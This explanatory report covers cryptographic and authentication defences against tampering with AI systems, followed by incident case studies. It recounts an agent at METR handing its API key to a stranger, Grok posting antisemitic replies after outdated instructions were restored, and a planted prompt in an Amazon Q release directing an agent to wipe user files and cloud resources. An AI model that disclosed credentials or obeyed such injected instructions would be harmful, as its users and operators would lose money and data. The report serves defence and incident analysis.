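# Authentication and cryptography against third-party tampering with AI systems: what they guarantee and what they do not

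## What authentication and cryptography can and cannot establish

Third-party tampering with an AI system is a change to the system, or to its inputs or outputs, made by someone other than the operator without the operator's authorisation. Operators defend against it mostly with tools from ordinary computer security. Authentication checks that a request or message comes from the holder of a particular credential or key. Cryptography supplies the mathematics behind many of those checks and also lets people check whether a file or message has changed since a known party vouched for it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against third parties.

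Authorisation is a separate decision about what an authenticated party may do. A payment service can verify that a request came from the accounts department, but it must still check whether the department may pay out that sum. Neither step establishes whether the request is sensible.

### Where an outsider can intervene

A company might offer its customers an assistant built on a large language model that it rents from a provider. The company's own software reaches the model through an API (an interface through which one program calls another over the internet), using a credential that is usually a long secret string called an API key. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the company's name and at its expense. The company also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. An outsider who can edit the system prompt can change the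 assistant's behaviour for all users at once without changing the model itself.

An outsider can also attack through the model's inputs, which include users' questions and the emails, web pages and documents that the model reads for them. The model may treat text in any of these as an instruction, and an attack that exploits this is known as prompt injection. Other targets are the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced, and the software that runs them. An outsider can replace either with an altered copy, on the operator's own machines or earlier, at a supplier.

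The remaining target is the model's output, which an intermediary can alter on its way to the user without touching the model. The damage is greatest when the model is an agent, which acts through software tools. An agent's output includes tool calls, which are structured requests to send an email, run a program or pay a bill. The receiving software usually carries them out without a person reading them first.

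### Hashes, codes and signatures

The simplest cryptographic tool is the hash function. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies, defines it in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* as a function that maps a message of any length to a short digest of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the message yields an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest, so the digest serves as a fingerprint. Someone who downloads a file of model weights can compute its digest and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the two files are the same. But computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who swaps the file can also compute the new file's digest. The comparison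 therefore detects the swap only if the attacker could not also replace the published digest.

A message authentication code (MAC) removes that weakness by adding a secret. Sender and receiver share a key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST standard, specify the most widely used construction:

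T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here M is the message, H is the hash function, and K₀ is the secret key brought to a standard length. ipad and opad are fixed public constants, ⊕ XORs two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The inner hash mixes the key with the message, and the outer hash mixes the key with the result. The outer hash prevents a forgery that a single hash would allow. With SHA-256 and similar functions, someone who sees the plain hash of a key followed by a message can compute the hash of the same key followed by a longer message, without knowing the key.

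A matching tag shows that someone who knows the key produced it for exactly this message, but not which of the two key-holders did, since the receiver could have computed the tag too. The assurance is therefore not transferable, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out. A receiver cannot prove to a court or an auditor who sent a message by presenting the message and its tag.

A recipient can pass a digital signature on to others, who can check it for themselves. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The checker must have the right public key, because if they accept an attacker's key as the developer's, the attacker's signatures will verify. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority,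 that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address. The checker then needs to know only the authorities' public keys, which come with the browser or operating system, and to trust the authorities to have checked who owns each key.

Engineers use hash chains for records that accumulate over time. Each record contains the digest of the record before it. If someone later edits record 5, its digest changes and no longer matches the copy in record 6. The editor can update that copy, but doing so changes record 6's digest, so record 7 must be updated too, and so on to the end of the log. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that someone who checks it can detect an alteration. The check requires no secret key, but it does require a copy of the latest digest, kept where the editor cannot reach it. Without that copy, the editor can rewrite everything from record 5 onwards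 and the chain will still be consistent.

### TLS and bearer tokens

Most traffic between users, operators and model providers travels over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used by https web addresses. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. TLS is designed so that, even if an attacker completely controls the network, the client can be sure which server it has reached, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can modify the data undetected.

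Usually, the server sends its certificate, then a signature over the opening exchange, which shows that it holds the certificate's private key. A MAC over the same exchange confirms that both sides have the same secret keys. From then on, each side encrypts every record and adds a check that detects alteration.

All of this applies to a single connection between two endpoints, but many real paths have more than one connection. A company may place a gateway in front of its servers, or a developer may send requests through an API router, which forwards them to one of several model providers and relays the answers. Such an intermediary ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the provider. Rescorla notes that the protocol's security analysis then covers the two connections separately. Even if both are secure, the intermediary can read and change the message between them.

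One remedy is to sign the message itself as well as protecting the connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines signatures and MACs over chosen parts of a web request or response, which are intended to remain valid when intermediaries transform the rest. Whether this is enough depends on the use. Patton (2025) wrote on the IETF HTTP group's mailing list that he and a colleague doubted it would be enough for a new IETF effort on authenticating web bots. They proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it.

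TLS always authenticates the server, but authenticating the client is optional. API providers commonly leave that option unused and instead identify customers by an API key sent inside the protected channel. Such a key is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any party possessing it can use without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key. The token must therefore stay secret both in storage and in transit, and TLS protects it only in transit. A valid token establishes that the sender has it, but not how the sender obtained it.

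Alternatively, the client can prove that it holds a key it never sends. *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2014) proposes this for cases that need more protection. A thief who copies a token tied to that key from a log file still lacks the key, but a thief who takes over the client's machine may get both.

### Unforgeability

MACs and signatures are meant to be unforgeable, which means that an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid tag for any new message, except with negligible probability, one too small to matter in practice. This must hold even if the attacker has collected many messages with their valid tags, possibly including messages of the attacker's own choosing. A single success, even on a meaningless message, counts as a break. Cryptographers call this an existential forgery, and Sönmez Turan and Brandão distinguish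 it from a universal forgery, the ability to tag any message at will.

Suppose a company's accounting agent issues the tool call "pay 100 to A". The software around the agent uses a key it shares with the payment service to attach a 256-bit HMAC tag. An attacker who controls a relay but does not have the key then changes the call to "pay 900 to B". When the payment service recomputes the tag for the message it received, the result does not match the original tag.

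The attacker's simplest recourse is to guess. With N = 2^t different guesses at a tag of λ bits, the probability that one of them is right is

2^t / 2^λ = 2^(t−λ).

An attacker who makes 2^40 guesses (about 1.1 trillion) at a 256-bit tag has a 2^(40−256) = 2^−216 chance of success, or roughly one in 10^65. The attacker also cannot test guesses privately, because without the key they must send each one to the payment service, which can count them. At a million guesses a second, sending them all would take nearly 13 days.

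Attacks better than guessing are conceivable. Sönmez Turan and Brandão rate HMAC with SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against forgery in general, so a forgery would take around 2^128 computations, which is still far out of reach. The proof behind the rating assumes that the inner step of the hash function looks random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers accept this unproven assumption because attempts to break it have failed.

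Some systems shorten the tag to save space, which makes it easier to guess. Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow tags as short as 32 bits if the system limits failed attempts. With a 64-bit tag and a tolerated forgery risk of 2^−40, the system must retire the key after 2^24 failures, about 16.8 million. With a 32-bit tag, the same number of guesses would succeed with probability 2^−8, or one in 256.

The definition covers only forgeries of new messages, so it does not rule out replay. An attacker who records "pay 100 to A" with its genuine tag can send it again, and the tag will verify a second time. To stop this, the sender has to include something unique in the tagged message, such as a serial number, and the receiver has to remember which numbers it has already accepted. TLS lets a returning client save time by sending data in its first message, but that data has no inherent protection against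 replay. Rescorla therefore tells clients to send early only data that would do no harm if it arrived twice, which excludes payment orders.

### One altered payment, three systems

Follow "pay 900 to B", with its wrong tag, into three payment services that all use the same HMAC and the same key.

One service recomputes the tag before it pays. The tags differ, the service refuses, and no money moves.

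Another service pays whatever arrives, including an altered message that reads "pay 900 to B", and logs each message with its tag. A week later, an auditor recomputes the tags and finds the mismatch. The company now knows which message was altered, and can look for the relay that did it and try to recover the 900. This helps, but B has already had the money for a week. If the log is also a hash chain, the whole chain still verifies because nobody has edited the log since the service recorded the altered message, so only the tag reveals the change.

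The last service also stores the tags, but no one ever checks them. The tag would fail a check as surely as in the other two cases, yet no one finds out until A complains about an unpaid bill.

The mathematics is identical in all three services, with the same odds of one in 10^65 against the attacker, but only the service that checks before paying prevents the payment. One of the definitions of integrity that NIST collects in its glossary is "the prevention of the unauthorized modification of information". Shirey (2007) is more cautious in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, explaining under *data integrity service* that such a service can only detect and report a change, and that prevention would take an error-free system to which no malicious user has access. Shirey's glossary is one author's recommendation and has no force as a standard, but it fits this example better, because the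 HMAC did not stop the relay from altering the message in any of the three cases, and checking it first only prevented the resulting payment.

### From detection to prevention

Detection turns into prevention of harm when four conditions hold together:

1. The check covers the thing that matters.
2. The keys and reference values are out of the attacker's reach.
3. The check comes before the act.
4. A failed check blocks the act.

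Security engineers call the last of these enforcement.

Coverage is easy to get wrong because a check that covers only part of a message still passes. If the accounting software tagged only the amount, an attacker could change the recipient and the tag would still verify. The signatures that Backman and colleagues define let the signer choose which parts of a message to cover, and the rest can be changed without detection. A subtler failure occurs when the signer and the recipient interpret the same message differently. In *Re: Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*, a discussion that followed Patton's post, one participant warned that signing an abstract message invites exploitable errors, pointed to the many vulnerabilities in software for signing XML documents, and advised signing the raw bytes. Tagging a call also doesn't protect against tampering that happens before the call exists.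 If a doctored invoice causes the agent itself to issue "pay 900 to B", the software tags that call correctly and every later check passes.

Keys are the most obvious target because an attacker who reads the shared HMAC key can compute the right tag for any message. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require the key to be kept secret, along with intermediate values that some software stores to save time, which would also let an attacker compute tags. Reference values don't need to be secret, but they must be protected from change. They include the published digest of a model's weights, the public key for checking a signature and the latest digest of a hash chain. If an operator keeps a log and the only copy of its latest digest on one server, anyone who takes over that server can change both so that the check still passes.

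The order of checking and acting matters even in TLS. A server may send data before the client has authenticated itself, and Rescorla warns that this data goes to an unauthenticated peer. If the client then fails to authenticate, the server can close the connection but cannot take the data back. Ordinary records avoid this problem because TLS decrypts and verifies them in a single operation, according to a passage from the earlier TLS 1.3 standard quoted in OpenJDK's *JDK 8235311*. A receiver should therefore never get altered text to act on. Payments, sent emails and deleted files are also slow or impossible to reverse, so if an agent's tool calls are checked only afterward, the check can find a problem but cannot prevent the action.

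Even a check that detects tampering in time won't stop it if the software only logs a warning and continues. TLS requires software to end the connection when a record fails verification.

Even when all four conditions hold, an attacker who controls the relay can delete "pay 100 to A" or hold it back for a month. While the message is missing, the payment service has no tag to check. The integrity check in SNMPv2, an older protocol for managing network equipment, has this limit. According to the specification text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Data Integrity Mechanism*, the check protects only individual messages, and other parts of the protocol give limited protection against reordering, delay and duplication. Serial numbers reveal a missing message once the next one arrives, and a deadline reveals a late one, but neither ensures that the payment is made.

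Blocking altered data can also interrupt service, and attackers can exploit this. Because TLS ends the connection at the first bad record, anyone able to corrupt one record in transit can cut the connection off. DTLS, a variant for networks that may lose or reorder packets, can continue after a bad record because its records do not depend on one another as TLS records do. Its implementations should generally discard the bad record silently and continue, according to the passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. Attackers can also interrupt service by exploiting the limit on failed guesses at shortened tags. An attacker who cannot hope to forge a 64-bit tag can still send 16.8 million invalid ones, and the payment service must then retire its key and stop taking orders until the company installs a new one.

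## Stolen API keys: METR, Gemini and the trade in model access

An API key is a bearer token, so a thief who presents a stolen one passes the provider's check, and the provider bills the customer for the thief's usage.

### Three weeks on METR's key

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do, published an account of such a theft on 31 August. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the public internet, behind a login page that used Google accounts. The server also held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer. The key gave access only to public models.

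The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model had written its code from a person's descriptions. A fault in the code silently switched off the login check, but METR does not say what triggered the fault. For several days, anyone who found the dashboard's address could use it.

Engineers call this failing open. Software needs a rule for what to do when a check cannot run, perhaps because a setting is missing or the login service does not respond. A system that fails open lets the request through, while one that fails closed refuses it. Failing closed also locks out legitimate users when the login service breaks, but they complain and someone repairs the fault. A login page that has stopped checking inconveniences nobody, so the fault can last for days.

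METR suspects that the attacker found the server through certificate transparency logs. These are public lists of newly issued website certificates, which let a site's owner spot a certificate that someone else obtained for the site. Attackers can also use them to find new sites, and METR thinks this attacker was looking for names that suggested hastily built AI tools. The attacker then asked one of the researcher's agents for its API key, and the agent gave it. Because the login check was off, the agent had no reliable way to tell a stranger from the researcher. The attacker also added their own SSH key to the server so that they could log in remotely later.

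Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to run models, usage that would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices, or roughly $29,000 a day. METR paid nothing because the developer had given it free credits. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond the one key.

METR's normal working habits helped to hide the theft. It runs large evaluations, so heavy usage looked normal, and its staff were used to seeing rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users the requests the provider had rejected. The credits were free, so no one received an alarming invoice, and METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. When staff finally realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced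 every credential on it.

### The resale market

In May, METR faced a separate campaign by attackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models, which is easy to sell. Security companies call stealing such access LLMjacking, a term the cloud security company Sysdig says it coined in 2024. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes underground markets for model credentials and victims billed hundreds of thousands of dollars.

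Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* draws on Google's findings to describe several ways attackers obtain access. Some collect API keys that developers have accidentally published with their code on GitHub. One group tested such keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. More often, attackers start with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, which a program uses to log in to a company's cloud account. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 also set up a fake portal for joining a community of model users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. Such a token is issued after a successful login, so the thief needs neither the password nor the second factor.

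Attackers also use malware to steal keys. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, which covers an earlier Google report from September 2026, describes programs that search developers' computers for files where AI tools store API keys as plain text. Attackers have stolen other keys through malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that routes requests to models. A dishonest API router can also misuse any key that a customer gives it.

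A company that doesn't use AI can still receive a large bill for it. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers broke in and switched on AI services that had been off. One intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models, according to Google's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The same intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits, while watching the provider's billing page to track the charges.

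Attackers who steal model access often leave the selling to resellers. Google calls these services LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes from the price that Jet Night could only make a profit with stolen keys. An attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

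This was an extreme case, though other victims also lost money quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as seeing charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the attackers. Jet Night was not the first reseller. In January 2026, Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reported that Pillar Security had traced a similar business, silver.inc, which sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent off. Much of its supply came from model servers that their owners had left open to the internet without authentication, so the attackers did not need to steal a key to use them.

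### Public identifiers that came to open Gemini

Some of the keys that opened Google's Gemini models had never been secret. For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps could safely appear in a web page's source code, where any visitor can read them. The keys only identified which customer's project to bill. Joe Leon, then working with Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, showed in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* how this advice became dangerous.

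Suppose a developer creates an API key for a map and publishes it on the company's website, as Google instructed. Three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. Unless someone has restricted the old key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too, and Leon found that Google gave the developer no warning. Anyone who copies the key from the page can run models at the company's expense, use up its quota, and read files and cached text that the company has stored through the Gemini API. The key hasn't changed and still identifies the same project, but Google's authorisation rules now let its holder do much more.

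Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been in the source of a product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported that the security company Quokka, in a separate search of 250,000 Android apps, found over 35,000 Google keys. That figure counts all Google keys, whether or not they gave access to Gemini.

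There is little evidence that criminals used the flaw. In February 2026, The Hacker News found no confirmed case. It mentioned a Reddit user who claimed that a thief had run up $82,314 in charges on a stolen Google Cloud key in two days, compared with a usual $180 a month. Nobody had verified the claim, and it does not show how the thief got the key.

Google first responded in November 2025 that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after Truffle Security sent it examples from Google's own websites. Google then began to block the exposed keys from Gemini and said that new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, would give access only to Gemini by default. In early February 2026, it was still working on the underlying cause.

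### Stolen computing power and manipulation

The attacker who took METR's key stole computing power. They could use the key to send requests, but not to change the models or the answers that METR's researchers received. Most of the resale trade is the same kind of theft. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that some attackers generate AI usage solely to inflate the victim's bill, a practice that the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting. The Gemini keys also exposed private files, which is a breach of confidentiality. None of this changes what the victim's AI system does, although a company's own assistant may stop answering once its quota runs out.

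A stolen credential allows tampering when it lets the thief change an AI system or act in its name. At METR, the attacker's remote login to the researcher's server was potentially more dangerous in this respect than the API key, because someone who controls a server can usually change the agents running on it. METR's investigation found no sign that the attacker had done so.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and message each other, came much closer. Its founder said that he had not written any of its code himself. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change its whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they found the database's key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, which hosts the database, intends that kind of key to be public. The key is safe as long as the database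 has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had left those rules out. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

The database contained an API token for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz found that anyone who copied a token could have posted and sent messages as that agent, even a popular one, and Moltbook would have accepted the messages as genuine. Wiz reports no case of a stranger doing this. In a test, Wiz was also able to edit other people's posts. An attacker could have used that access to place hostile instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Some private messages also contained OpenAI keys, so the leak could have supplied the trade in stolen computing power.

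Moltbook's maintainer closed the holes in four rounds, finishing just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. After the first round, outsiders could no longer read the tokens, but they could still edit posts for another 75 minutes. Any token that someone has already copied keeps working after the database is closed, until the site replaces it.

Even when a token's rightful owner was using it, Moltbook could not tell whether an AI model or a person with a simple script was posting. About 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents.

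### What each remedy changes

Either of two measures would have prevented the METR theft. If the login page had failed closed, the attacker could not have reached the agent. If the researcher had kept the METR key off the personal server, the agent would have had no METR key to expose. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines. The other common remedies limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential.

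If the thief spends r dollars an hour, the key works for T hours after the theft, and the account has a spending cap of C dollars, the loss is

L = min(C, r × T).

At METR, r averaged about $1,200 an hour, T was three weeks and there was no cap. In the Jet Night case, r was about $125,000 an hour and T was under eight hours.

**Short-lived tokens** reduce T. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, T. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, recommends them over permanent API keys. A token that expired after an hour would have been worth about $1,200 to METR's attacker, but at Jet Night's pace even an hour is expensive. The software also needs a way to get new tokens, which an intruder may be able to use too. Business Standard describes a CrowdStrike case from May 2026 in which the attacker used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials. Short lifetimes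 would have limited METR's loss only if the attacker could not renew the token, but the attacker had a remote login to the server and might have been able to collect new tokens there for as long as the server ran.

**Narrow scope** limits what a token can access. It would have prevented the Gemini problem, because a key restricted to Maps does not gain access to Gemini when someone enables it later. METR's key was already fairly narrow. It gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's confidential data, which helps explain why METR lost credits and nothing worse. A key limited to one cheap model would have lowered r. Scope offers less protection if the thief can widen it. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker was at first blocked from the models, but then raised the account's permissions and completed the steps needed for access.

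**Spending caps** set C. A $5,000 cap would have limited METR's loss to $5,000 even if nobody had noticed the theft. It would also have stopped METR's own work on that key once the thief reached the limit, which is a drawback for an organisation that runs large experiments. METR could not set a cap and has since added spending alerts where possible. An alert only helps if someone reads it and acts, and METR's staff had been getting so many spurious errors that they took little notice of them. A cap must also cover the whole account, because the intruder who kept creating new service accounts would have evaded a limit on any single one.

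Rate limits work similarly but restrict the rate r. The attacker CrowdStrike described sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limit slowed them down.

**Revocation** ends T, but only after someone has noticed the theft. It stopped METR's loss after three weeks. It can also take longer than users expect. Google told users who deleted a key: "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon's May 2026 report for the security company Aikido, measured the actual delay in ten trials. In each, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected all of them for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to nearly 23.

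The delay arises because a deletion spreads gradually through Google's servers, and requests using the deleted key still succeed on any server it has not yet reached. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. Ten trials by one team are a small sample, and Leon points out that an attacker sending requests faster might have found that the key worked for longer. Google closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google to regard the delay as a known property of the system and not as a security flaw, so Google does not seem to dispute that the delay exists.

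At Jet Night's pace, 23 minutes would cost up to $48,000. The same tests found that Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute and its service account keys after about five seconds, delays that would cost around $2,100 and $170. Google's systems can therefore cut off keys much faster, but even a few seconds can matter. Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae showing that a deleted Amazon key remained usable for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials that would outlast it.

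**Bound tokens** implement the proof-of-possession idea that Hunt and colleagues proposed, and the IETF has since standardised two ways of making them. With mutual TLS, the client authenticates itself with a certificate when it opens the connection, just as the server does. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, and the provider rejects the token on any connection where the client has not proved that it holds the certificate's private key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a statement of each request's method and web address, the time and a unique number. The provider checks the signature against the public key identified in the token.

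Because DPoP does not depend on a particular TLS connection, it can work through a gateway. However, its signature does not cover the content of the request, so the proof would remain valid even if the gateway altered the prompt.

METR could have adopted either method only if the model developer had supported it. The protection would also have depended on where the private key was stored. If it had been in an ordinary file on the researcher's server, the attacker could have taken it along with the token. If it had been in a security chip that signs on request and never releases the key, the attacker could still have used the remote login to send requests, but only from that server, and METR could have ended the access by switching the server off.

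## Changed system prompts: Grok and Amazon Q

A changed system prompt affects every user of an assistant, and the change can pass every check if it comes through the channel the operator uses for its own edits.

### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI did not hide the prompt. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) described, a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. Grok called Musk a "notable contender" and disclosed the instruction.

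Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Euronews confirmed this. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt let users detect the change, but nothing at xAI had stopped it from going live.

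On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the modification unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

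xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The statement did not give the wording of the change, the person responsible or the way they had got past the review. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what happened inside the company that runs it.

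xAI attributed the February change to an employee, and its remedies after May were also aimed at employees. On its account, then, neither case was third-party tampering. They still matter here because a credential check establishes only whose credential made a change. It cannot distinguish an employee's improper edit from a proper one, or the employee from a thief who has stolen their login. If one employee could put a new instruction in front of all of Grok's users, an outsider with that employee's access could have done the same.

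### An outsider's prompt in an official Amazon release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant for programmers. One version is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, with more than 950,000 installations according to Red Hot Cyber. Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer is supposed to decide whether to accept it.

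In July 2025, an outsider got around that decision. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), explained that its build service, CodeBuild, can automatically build and test the code in a pull request. The build machine holds a token for the GitHub repository, and a stranger's code running on that machine could read the token from memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) described the extension's token as "inappropriately scoped". The token allowed its holder to write to the repository, so the outsider could commit code without a maintainer's approval.

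According to Red Hot Cyber, the outsider added the hostile code on 13 July, and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Amazon's release process picked it up automatically. A customer who compared the download with Amazon's digest for that version would have found a match, because the hostile file was the official release. AWS later published the digest to identify the version customers should remove.

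The added code contained a prompt telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and claimed they could have done far more damage.

Amazon says the prompt did no damage because the code contained a syntax error. Its bulletin says the code failed to execute. According to the more precise vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code did run when a user launched the extension, but the error prevented it from calling Q's command-line tool, which would have received the prompt. The attacker's mistake therefore protected customers after Amazon's own controls had let the code through. Amazon then revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version.

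The attacker's text would have reached Amazon Q as an ordinary user request, and the attacker did not change the system prompt. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) disclosed a later weakness in the software behind the Q extensions. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically.

### Signing and approving changes

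Requiring signed commits would have helped Amazon more than xAI. Developers would have to sign each change with a private key, and the repository would refuse any change without a valid signature from an approved person. The token stolen from Amazon let the attacker write to the repository but not sign as a developer. The requirement would therefore have blocked the hostile code, provided that the build machine held no signing key and the hosting service did not sign changes on behalf of whoever was logged in. At xAI, the employee could have validly signed the February change with their own key. The signature would have recorded who made the change, which would have helped an investigation but not protected users in the meantime.

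Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the February change, unless that person had also thought the change would help. xAI had a review process at the time of the May incident, but someone went around it, so the deployment software has to enforce the rule. At Amazon, the same rule would have stopped the outsider from committing code alone, as long as the stolen token could not override it.

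A two-person rule gives little protection when one stolen token can supply the second approval, and some tokens can. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz used a related weakness to obtain a token for the repository of a widely used AWS programming library. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the token belonged to an automated account with full administrator rights. The researchers used it to make their own account an administrator, which let them approve any pull request and push code directly. AWS said in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that it had fixed the main fault within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

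Neither control protects a prompt that an attacker can edit after it is approved. The consulting firm McKinsey kept the system prompts for its internal assistant, Lilli, in an ordinary database. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into that database without any credentials by exploiting a long-known type of flaw in how software passes user input to a database. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that the agent gained write access to 95 system prompts. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli worked for 43,000 users.

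D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, so the public record does not independently prove all of its claims. McKinsey said it had fixed the faults within hours and that outside investigators had found no evidence of access to client data.

Signing system prompts addresses this kind of attack. The operator signs each approved prompt with a key stored outside the database. Before the model runs, the software checks the signature and refuses any prompt that fails. Someone who can write to the database can replace the text but cannot sign the replacement. They could restore an older prompt with its genuine signature, so the software must also check that the version is current. They could also take the assistant offline by corrupting the prompt.

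*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a simpler version in simulation. The design compares a SHA-256 digest of the agent's system prompt with the approved digest and blocks the model from running if they differ. The check runs in the same process as the rest of the system, so it offers little protection against an attacker who controls that process. It also runs only once, when a request first arrives.

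A load-time check would have stopped the February change at xAI only if getting a signature required approval from someone other than the employee who made the change. If the deployment software had signed whatever an employee pushed, Grok would have loaded the altered prompt with a valid signature. The check would not have helped Amazon's customers, because Q's own system prompt was unchanged.

### Published prompts and running prompts

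A public log of prompt versions gives outsiders a chance to notice a change, though it cannot block one. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. The company changed the prompt and posted the new text on GitHub, where Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, could identify the relevant line. That month, Fortune (2025) could also compare Grok's latest instructions on media bias with those from two months earlier.

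GitHub repositories use Git, which stores changes as a hash chain, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect a rewritten history. The dates are less reliable because the person who records a change can set them. Willison (2026), for example, turned Anthropic's published prompts into a browsable Git history with what he called fake commit dates. Even an unaltered history with correct dates shows only what the company published, and the live service may be running something else.

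That happened at xAI less than two months after its promises. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to other code brought a set of outdated instructions back into the Grok bot on X. The bot then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, in which the company blamed lines such as one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

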